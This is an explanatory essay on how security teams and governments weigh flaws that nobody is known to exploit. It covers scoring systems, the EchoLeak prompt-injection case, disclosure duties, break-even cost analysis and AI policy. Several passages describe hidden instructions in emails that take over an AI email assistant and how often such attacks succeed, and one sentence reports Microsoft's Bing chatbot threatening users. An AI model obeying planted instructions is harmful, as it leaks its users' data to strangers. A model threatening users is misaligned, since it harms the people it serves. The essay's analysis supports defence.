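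The question "Will anyone exploit prompt injection?" was too broad to be useful because it covered three outcomes, and a single probability for all of them would have been badly wrong for at least one. A forecaster could have been fairly confident that somebody would plant malicious instructions on the web within three years, since doing so takes almost no money or effort and the method was public. An attack that changed a real product was less certain. Large-scale use of researchers' most advanced prompts was less likely still, and Google had found little sign of it by early 2026.

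The workshop's predictions hold up reasonably well by this standard. Attempts did become more frequent, and the fake licence and the advertisement for military glasses were both meant to make money. The workshop's participants do not seem to have foreseen that so many of the instructions would come from website owners trying to keep AI systems away.

People who dismissed the danger in 2023 because few incidents had been recorded were wrong about whether attacks would come, though they have been closer to right about the amount of visible harm. Cline is only one event, so it is limited evidence of who forecast well. A forecaster who had given such an attack a 60 per cent chance thought it three times as likely as one who had said 20 per cent, which is modest evidence in favour of the first. A larger set of dated forecasts, covering attacks that happened and attacks that didn't, would be a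 fairer test.

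## How security teams rank flaws that nobody is known to exploit

A security team has to choose which flaws to fix this month and can't wait years to see which forecasts come true. Mell and Spring cite research in which companies fix about 16 per cent of their vulnerabilities a month. Fixing them is slow because a team has to test each patch with the company's other software, and some flaws need manual changes instead. Mell and Spring also cite an estimate that observers have seen attacks on only 5 per cent of vulnerabilities. The backlog would matter little if each month's fixes always included those flaws. Nobody can identify them reliably in advance, so teams use ranking systems, which differ in how they treat a lack of known exploitation.

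### Not looking and not finding

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The vendor usually supplies a base score, which reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it would do. Customers can then add what they know about attacks under "Exploit Maturity". *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the version 4 specification from FIRST, the non-profit that runs CVSS, defines four values for Exploit Maturity.

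| Value | When it applies | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Someone has reported an attack, even a failed one, or tools exist that make attacks easier | None |
| Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, but the team knows of no attacks or such tools | Lowers it |
| Unreported | The team knows of no public exploit code, attacks or tools | Lowers it further |
| Not Defined | The team has no reliable information about attacks | None, because the formula assumes "Attacked" |

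When two teams know of no attacks on a flaw, only the team with reliable information gives the flaw a lower score. Stephens drew the same distinction between looking out of a cabin and seeing no bear tracks, and never looking out.

The distinction is cruder than a detection probability, because a team that checks one free list and a team that checks ten sources can both choose "Unreported" and lower their scores by the same amount. FIRST recommends using several sources, since many are incomplete, but leaves the choice to each team. For an AI assistant whose logs would not show an attack, "Not Defined" may be more accurate even after a search, because no reliable information exists.

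Assuming the worst by default is too pessimistic for most flaws, since only 3 to 5 per cent of CVEs have known exploits, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. Vendors and the US National Vulnerability Database usually publish only base scores. A team that never adds its own information will give two equally severe flaws the same priority, even if attackers are exploiting one and have ignored the other.

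### A record of the present and a forecast

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads to an action rather than a score. One of its questions is whether anyone has exploited the flaw. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines three possible answers. "Active" requires credible public reports of real attacks. "Public PoC" means a proof of concept is available in the usual public collections or the method is well known. "None" means there is neither evidence of active exploitation nor a public proof of concept, and there is no separate answer for a flaw that nobody has checked.

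In its guide to SSVC, CISA warns that the answer about exploitation does not predict future exploitation, and advises analysts to record when they gave it. An answer of "none" therefore describes what was known at that time, and becomes less useful if nobody checks again.

EPSS, the model behind the NIST formula, forecasts exploitation over the next 30 days. According to Mell and Spring, it has several thousand inputs, including the product's maker, the age and type of the flaw, and whether exploit code is public. A flaw that nobody has exploited can therefore get a high score if it resembles flaws that attackers have used.

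Coverage and efficiency are two common measures of the accuracy of such forecasts. Suppose attackers will exploit 100 of 10,000 flaws, and a team fixes the 200 with the highest scores, including 70 of the 100. Its coverage is 70 per cent, because it fixed 70 of the 100 flaws that attackers will exploit, and its efficiency is 35 per cent, because 70 of its 200 repairs were needed. Fixing more flaws usually raises coverage but lowers efficiency. Mell and Spring report that version 3, released in March 2023, performed well on both measures in its designers' tests. But those tests can count only exploitation that somebody observed.

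Mell and Spring advise against using EPSS alone, because its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. They suggest setting the score to 100 per cent for any flaw on a KEV list. CERT/CC's *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points* also discusses using EPSS with other evidence of exploitation.

### The deadlines in BOD 26-04

US civilian agencies also have to meet deadlines. CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, sets them using four yes-or-no questions. Three are about the flaw itself, including whether a successful attack gives total control, and CISA answers them for every CVE. Each agency must answer the fourth, which is whether the affected system is publicly exposed. The table follows the full set of combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

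| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Deadline if not on CISA's list | Deadline if on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
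| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

For the most dangerous combination, in the last row, an agency gets no extra time to repair a flaw just because nobody is known to exploit it. The lack of a listing matters much more for a system that strangers can't reach, because the agency can postpone repairing an unlisted flaw there until the next major upgrade.

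An agency's duty to check for intruders also depends on whether the flaw is listed. If an unlisted flaw meets the other three conditions, the agency must fix it within three days, but the directive's deadlines don't require it to check whether someone has already used the flaw. An early attack may then go unnoticed, which may keep the flaw off the list.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance doesn't cover attacks that begin before CISA lists a flaw, or flaws that have no patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can give an agency more time.

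### EchoLeak under each system

EchoLeak's public record makes it possible to compare the systems on a flaw that researchers demonstrated and nobody is known to have exploited.

| System | Result for EchoLeak | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 9.3 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (National Vulnerability Database) | Severity, leaving out exploitation |
| CVSS 3.1 with Microsoft's exploit and repair values | 8.1 | Severity, with a small reduction |
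| SSVC exploitation value | None | Evidence as of 14 June 2025 |
| EPSS | 0.1% in early July 2025, 7.2% in November 2026 | Chance of observed exploitation within 30 days |
| CISA's KEV list | Not listed | Whether CISA has confirmed exploitation |
| BOD 26-04 | 3 days if publicly exposed, 60 if not | How soon an agency would have to fix it |

A team ranking flaws in July 2025 would have put EchoLeak near the bottom of its list if it used only EPSS, and near the top if it used Microsoft's base score. Both rankings could be right, because a severe attack can also be unlikely.

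CVSS lowers a flaw's score only slightly when no exploitation is known. Microsoft used version 3.1 and marked the exploit "unproven", which multiplies the score by 0.91. The official fix multiplies it by 0.95, and together they lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. The "unproven" rating alone would have lowered it to 8.5.

Under version 4, a team would have to decide whether Aim's published account counts as exploit code. In ordinary software, turning a description of a flaw into a working program can take a lot of work. A prompt injection attack is mostly text, so a detailed description may give an attacker nearly everything they need.

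CISA's "none" raises the same question, because that value also requires that no proof of concept be public. It is an awkward label for a flaw that became famous because researchers had demonstrated it. GCVE's copy of the record has linked to Aim's account since August 2025, yet the value has not changed. CISA may have decided that the account was not a usable exploit, or it may not have looked again.

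The deadline also depends on the flaw's technical impact and on whether the system is publicly exposed. CISA rated EchoLeak's impact "partial" on 11 June 2025 but had raised it to "total" by 14 June, according to the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE 2025 32711*. For a publicly exposed system, that change would now shorten the deadline from 14 days to three. It is unclear whether an email assistant counts as publicly exposed. CERT/CC's definition covers systems that untrusted people can reach over public networks. A stranger can't log in to an agency's Copilot, but can send an email that it will read. Automox reports that a system counts as exposed if any detection method shows that outsiders can reach it, but a network scan would not reveal that an assistant reads strangers' emails.

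The EPSS score is the hardest to explain, because it rose more than fiftyfold after Microsoft had removed the flaw. A change in the model or growing publicity might have raised it, but the chance of a successful attack had not gone up. The entry has a tag marking the product as exclusively a hosted service, so customers had no copy to patch. A team that sorted its work by score alone could still have put EchoLeak ahead of flaws on its own machines that it needed to fix.

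### What "not aware of any exploitation" commits a vendor to

Vendors often announce a flaw with the words "we are not aware of any exploitation". Read literally, this describes only what the vendor knew on that date. It would be false if the vendor knew of a confirmed case, but it doesn't mean that the vendor searched for one, keeps the logs needed to search, or will correct the statement if a victim turns up later.

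Microsoft also publishes its assessment in fixed categories, which can sound more certain. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives Microsoft's entries for another Copilot flaw as "Not Exploited" and, as a forecast, "Less Likely". "Not Exploited" reads as a fact, but without an account of how Microsoft looked for exploitation, a customer should treat it as meaning that Microsoft knew of none.

A more useful statement would be: "We searched all customers' logs from January to May for emails of this type and found only the researchers' tests." A customer could then judge how likely the search was to find an attack, and so how much to lower their estimate of the chance that someone had exploited the flaw.

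Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any active exploitation they learn of in their products. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

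Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't meet that definition, so it doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to report a flaw like EchoLeak.

The duty makes a manufacturer's "not aware" somewhat better evidence, because hiding a known attack now risks a fine. It helps much less with attacks that nobody notices, since the deadlines start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of one. It is also harder to tell which hosted AI services are covered. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, so it may apply to an assistant built into installed software but not to a chatbot offered only as a website.

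### AI flaws that the systems leave out

A flaw without a CVE number has no EPSS score and no deadline under the federal directive, and CISA can't add it to its list. Anyone can still work out a CVSS score or answer the SSVC questions for it, but somebody first has to accept that the problem is a vulnerability.

AI vendors often don't. Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies they studied by how they treat reports of AI flaws. Only 46 clarified how outsiders should report them, 115 had policies that didn't mention them, and 103 either rejected such reports or had no reporting channel at all. Acceptance also varied with the type of flaw:

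| Type of AI flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

Jailbreaking means persuading a model to break its own safety rules. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing every one may be impossible. The first is a sensible reason to treat a jailbreak differently from EchoLeak, where a stranger attacks somebody else, but it is less convincing if the user wants the model's help to harm other people. The second may be true, but a vendor's inability to fix a flaw doesn't make the flaw less dangerous.

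Other vendors excluded AI flaws because the model was behaving as expected, researchers couldn't reproduce the result consistently, or the report showed no clear effect on security. Some of these exclusions save staff from reading thousands of complaints about odd answers, but they may also give researchers no reason to report an early version of an attack that later becomes serious.

CISA lists only flaws that have a remedy. If attackers exploited a general weakness in how models handle instructions, and nobody had a remedy, the weakness could be missing from CISA's list even though the exploitation was well known. An owner who took its absence as a sign of low risk would mistake a high risk for a low one.

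Attacks on models are also hard to rate because they fail unpredictably. Under CERT/CC's definitions, an attack that gives total control only with a low random probability counts as "partial" impact. Suppose an email containing a hidden instruction takes over an assistant 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who sends 100 such emails has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the flaw is unlisted, exposed and automatable, rating its impact "partial" because a single email usually fails would give an agency 14 days to fix it, even though an attacker might succeed within an afternoon.

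### Whether known exploitation should come first

The case for ranking flaws by known exploitation is that it directs limited effort to the ones attackers are using. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, attackers are exploiting 50 of them, and the company can fix 160 this month. If it chooses at random, it will fix about eight of the 50. If public reports identify 25 of the 50, it can fix those first, and its other 135 repairs will include three or four more by chance, for a total of about 28, more than three times as many.

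Even poor reporting helps. If the public knows about only five of the 50, fixing those first and choosing the rest at random would deal with about 12. The gain is smaller because the company is mostly guessing. It could do better by prioritizing exposed systems and severe flaws. A decision based on known exploitation is also easier to defend to a manager than one based on a forecast, because the exploitation has already happened.

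The argument against waiting until a flaw is listed as exploited is that a company then relies on other organisations to be attacked first, to notice and to tell the public. In Garrity's data for early 2026, nearly a quarter of the newly listed flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication.

Ranking flaws by known exploitation protects an ordinary company from mass attacks much better than it protects a likely target of espionage. If criminals attack 2,000 companies over two months and the flaw is listed after the first 20 attacks, the other 99 per cent have a chance to fix it in time. If a spy attacks only four companies and an investigator finds out a year later, the listing comes too late for all four.

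A listing can also come long after a flaw becomes public. The six flaws that CISA added to its list on one day in August 2026 included a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database and a 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component (Compliance Hub, 2026). A team that fixed only listed flaws would have left the libuser flaw open for eleven years. However, the listing doesn't show when attackers began using that flaw, which is useful only to someone who has already broken into the machine.

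## Deciding whether to act before any exploitation is known

Ranking systems help a team decide which flaw to fix first, but they don't show whether a fix is worth its cost. That depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the probability of an attack, so even an unlikely attack can justify an expensive fix.

### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of a fix, L the loss from a successful attack, and p the probability of such an attack over the period the fix would cover. A fix that removes the danger completely saves p × L on average, so it pays when:

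p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the fix costs $200,000 and an attack would cost $50 million, the fix is worth making whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.4 per cent. If the fix would stop only 80 per cent of attacks, the break-even probability rises to 0.5 per cent.

Here p is the chance that this company suffers the loss. Attackers are known to exploit about 1 per cent of published flaws, but they don't attack everyone who has a given flaw. If they would reach this company one time in ten, p is 0.1 per cent, which is below the break-even 0.4 per cent, and the company would be spending $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $50,000.

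The lack of known exploitation changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the break-even point. A company that halves its estimate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent should still pay for the fix, but one that halves it from 0.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent should not. The second company therefore has much more reason than the first to check how likely it was to hear of an attack if one had happened.

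The calculation can mislead if whoever pays for the fix would bear only part of the loss. Suppose a supplier would lose $5 million of the $50 million, and its 1,000 customers would lose $45,000 each. The supplier's break-even probability is 4 per cent. If the true probability is 1 per cent, the supplier will leave the flaw alone, although the fix would save everyone combined $500,000 on average. No single customer would pay for the fix either, because each expects to lose only $450. A contract or law that makes the supplier bear more of the loss can correct this.

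It can also mislead when the owner couldn't recover from the loss. A company with $60 million would have $10 million left after the attack. If each halving of its money is equally bad for it, a common way to model caution, its break-even probability falls from 0.4 per cent to 0.19 per cent. Money can't undo a death or make a leaked secret private again, so for harms like these an owner may set a limit on the probability instead of putting a price on the loss.

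Waiting is sometimes better than fixing the flaw or ignoring it. Suppose the chance of an attack this year is 0.6 per cent, and a month-long, $10,000 test has an even chance of showing that attackers can't reach the flaw in this company's setup. Waiting that month adds an average loss of about $25,000. The company then has a 50 per cent chance of still needing the $200,000 fix, so testing first costs about $135,000 on average, compared with $200,000 for fixing the flaw immediately. But if the company only waits a month to see whether anyone reports an attack, it takes on the same $25,000 average loss and may learn almost nothing.

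### Processors, pacemakers and voting machines

Defenders have often acted on a demonstration alone. In January 2018, researchers at Google and several universities published Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of flaw in the processors of most computers and phones. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but some of the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory. A malicious program can time memory reads to work out what is in the cache, and so recover passwords or other data it has no permission to read. The danger was greatest for cloud companies, which run different customers' programs on the same machine.

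Google told the chip makers about the flaws in June 2017, and the industry spent months preparing fixes even though nobody knew of any attacks. Microsoft said that its fixes would slow recent PCs by single-digit percentages and that many owners of older PCs would notice a slowdown. Some of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and the company told customers to stop installing them. Researchers also kept finding variants. The fixes for one of them, Retbleed, slowed processors by 14 to 39 per cent in its discoverers' tests in 2022.

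In 2021 a researcher found working Spectre attack code on a file-scanning site, but it seemed to come from a commercial testing tool made by Immunity. Years after Spectre and Meltdown were disclosed, nobody had publicly confirmed a malicious attack that used either flaw. That doesn't show that the fixes were a waste, because they may have prevented attacks. Criminals also had easier methods, and the discoverers warned that an attack would leave no trace in ordinary logs. The slowdown caused by the fixes was probably worth accepting for a cloud company, whose business depends on keeping customers' data apart. It was harder to justify for a laboratory computer that ran only its owner's programs, and Linux lets administrators turn the protections off.

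In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical, although it knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed. Patients kept their devices but had to visit a clinic for a software update of about three minutes. The fix for a pacemaker can itself endanger the patient, but without this one, someone nearby with the right radio equipment could have drained the battery or changed the heart's pacing. The security firm that found flaws in St. Jude's devices had shared its findings with an investor who was betting against the company's shares, but the FDA itself confirmed the danger.

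Based on earlier updates, Abbott expected the update to make 0.003 per cent of devices stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient had it. If such a failure were as bad as an attack, the update would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack over the pacemaker's remaining life was above 1 in 33,000. But a failure in a clinic, with staff and equipment at hand, is much less dangerous than one in the street, so the update was worthwhile even at a somewhat lower chance of attack. The FDA advised patients to discuss it with their doctors, and suggested that those who depended on their pacemakers have the update where temporary pacing was available.

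In April 2018 the FDA reported that 0.62 per cent of updates had failed to complete at first, nearly four times the 0.16 per cent that Abbott had expected. Technicians resolved all of these cases. No attack on a patient through the flaws has become public. An attacker would have had to get close to each victim, so the update may have prevented very few attacks, but it was only a small burden on each patient.

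For voting machines, officials relied mainly on precautions around the equipment. In June 2022 CISA published an advisory on nine flaws in Dominion's ImageCast X, a touchscreen voting machine. The computer scientists Alex Halderman and Drew Springall had found the flaws while examining a machine for a lawsuit in Georgia. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. An attacker would need physical access to the machines or to the system that prepares their files.

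CISA recommended software updates, seals, tests before the election and audits after it. Because many of these were already common practice, much of the extra burden was staff time. Georgia decided not to install Dominion's new software before the 2024 election because officials thought the job was too large to finish safely. Halderman and other experts objected, pointing out that outsiders had already copied the election software in one Georgia county in 2021. No one is known to have exploited the flaws during the 2022 or 2024 elections.

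Election audits make the absence of known exploitation more informative, because workers compare the text on a sample of paper ballots with the machine count. An audit would not expose a machine that also printed the wrong choice in the text, unless voters noticed. Halderman and colleagues ran a mock election in which a machine changed one vote on every ballot, and only 6.6 per cent of voters told a poll worker without prompting. At that rate, 50 altered ballots would still have about a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one complaint, although officials might dismiss a single complaint as the voter's own mistake.

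### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Even so, they planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses.

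Three days earlier, US agencies had described the discoveries in similar terms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's NCSC then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

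Hurrying can make sense even without an immediate threat, because an attacker can record traffic now and read it later. When two computers open a secure connection, they first use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt their messages with that key. An eavesdropper can record the whole exchange even if they can't read it. If someone later breaks the public-key method, the eavesdropper can work out the secret key from the recording and decrypt the messages. Switching to new algorithms protects only the connections made after the switch.

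Suppose a company's messages must stay secret for ten years, switching to a new encryption method takes three years, and spies will be able to break the old method eight years from now. A message that spies record today will be readable for the last two of its ten years, and one recorded just before the switch will be readable for the last five. If the company switches in six months instead of three years, it protects two and a half more years of messages, but it can't protect those that spies have already copied.

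The absence of known exploitation is almost no evidence here that none has happened. Spies can copy traffic from a cable without leaving a trace on either computer, and they would decrypt it on their own machines. The NSA says that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Three months before the announcement, *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) described this as a leading concern of security agencies.

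Recorded traffic is at risk only if the weaknesses affect the methods that computers use to agree on keys. If they affect digital signatures, an attacker could pose as a trusted software maker, as Flame's makers did, but couldn't read old messages. The companies have not said which it is. Withholding the details makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discovery, but also prevents most owners from estimating their risk. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the public has to work from "breadcrumbs" because, he understands, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

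That advice makes sense even without the details, because most large organisations already planned to replace their old cryptography. They therefore need to weigh the possible loss against only the extra cost of replacing it sooner, which lowers the break-even probability. The NSA also warns that organisations that delay may face costly replacement of equipment bought without the new algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new US national security systems must use these algorithms from 1 January.

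The new algorithms carry some risk too. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research that left it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, though it found no practical attack. Otto links the NSA's advice to that research, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the research is unrelated to the newly disclosed weaknesses. A website can reduce the risk by combining an old method of agreeing on keys with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. An organisation with few long-lived secrets can reasonably move more slowly than an embassy or a hospital.

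### When a cheaper precaution will do

A defence with a small break-even probability may still be a poor choice, because another defence may prevent the same loss for less money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this objection to "robust" models, which developers train to resist altered images and similar attacks. Robust training can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

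They compare the two kinds of model by the cost of their errors. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, z the accuracy that robust training gives up, and q the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. Leaving out training costs, the two break even when:

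cₙ(1 − q)(1 − A) + cₐq = [cₙ(1 − q) + cₐq] × (1 − A + z)

If the two kinds of error do equal harm, this reduces to z = A × q. If a normal model is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks on 1 per cent of its inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. The table extends the paper's example to other levels of harm and attack rates.

| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary error | Accuracy needed if 1% of inputs are attacks | Accuracy needed if 0.01% are attacks |
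|---|---|---|
| The same | 94.05% | 94.99% |
| 10 times as high | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| 100 times as high | 47.3% | 94.1% |

Robust training is worthwhile when attacks are rare only if it barely reduces accuracy. If attacks are common and expensive, even a robust model with poor accuracy can be better than an accurate one that attackers can fool. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful fraud may cost far more than an ordinary mistake, but they think most companies face too few attacks for robust training to be worthwhile.

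They recommend changing the system around the model instead. A company can digitally sign its training data so that later tampering can be detected, limit who may use the model, or have people check a random sample of its decisions. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office and took $77 million. Registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have made this much harder, whether or not the face-recognition model was robust.

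The formula's weak point is the attack rate. Raff and colleagues set it near zero for poisoned training data, partly on their own judgement, and say that nobody has observed some other attacks probably because they are difficult. But hidden poisoning is hard to detect, so its true rate could be higher than the recorded rate. Checking a random sample of decisions, as they advise, helps with attacks that a checker can recognise. If 3,000 checks find no attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the attack rate, which a company can use in the formula instead of a guess.

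The paper doesn't extend this advice to everyone. Governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products face stronger attackers or larger losses, and may need robust models as well. The paper also predicts that attacks on models will become more attractive as companies close easier routes.

The argument concerns models that classify things, but it applies well to AI assistants, since nobody has a reliable way to stop a language model from obeying hidden instructions. A company can require an employee's approval before its assistant sends anything outside the company. That reduces what an attacker can steal even if the model is fooled every time. Requiring approval causes some inconvenience, and it protects less if employees approve requests without reading them.

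### Whether governments should wait for incidents

Governments face the same choice with less information and with costs that fall on whole industries. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early on weak evidence, its measures may be unnecessary or ineffective. If it waits for stronger evidence, it may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it.

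*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting biases policy, because some harms are easier to document than others. Harms without precedent have no record, and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The paper also compares calls for more evidence about AI to how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used uncertainty to delay regulation.

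The comparison with tobacco and climate change is a fair warning about industry motives, but it is weaker evidence about AI risk. Those cases are famous because the dangers turned out to be real, and a fair test would also include false alarms. An industry can have selfish reasons for asking for evidence whether or not the danger is real.

Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by separating rules about what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on certain uses, from rules about how they work, such as a duty to report incidents. They accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, since these cost less and produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU was the only one of the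 seven jurisdictions they examined that had enacted a duty to report AI incidents as of February 2025.

Casper and colleagues were responding partly to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. They found its proposals too vague and criticised several of its authors for not disclosing their ties to AI companies. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and a larger group argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster. They favoured more testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms and protection for independent researchers.

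The two sides therefore agree on much of what to do first, but they differ on how much evidence a government needs before it imposes expensive restrictions. The break-even calculation shows why the answer depends on the restriction. If a rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is worth its cost when the probability of the disaster is above 1 per cent. If the rule would stop only one such disaster in ten, the break-even probability rises to 10 per cent. Critics of early regulation can accept that a disaster is possible and still doubt that a particular rule would prevent it.

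Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering AI systems "practically negligible", but detailed incident reports take staff time and can reveal weaknesses to attackers if they become public too soon. Monitoring and outside testing matter more than reporting for attacks that nobody notices.

The International AI Safety Report describes early-warning systems, in which new evidence of risk triggers measures that a government or company has chosen in advance. A count of confirmed victims may work as a trigger for ransomware, but it could stay at zero while attackers continued to steal by giving hidden instructions to email assistants. For that risk, a regulator would do better to use the success rate of independent testers' attacks.
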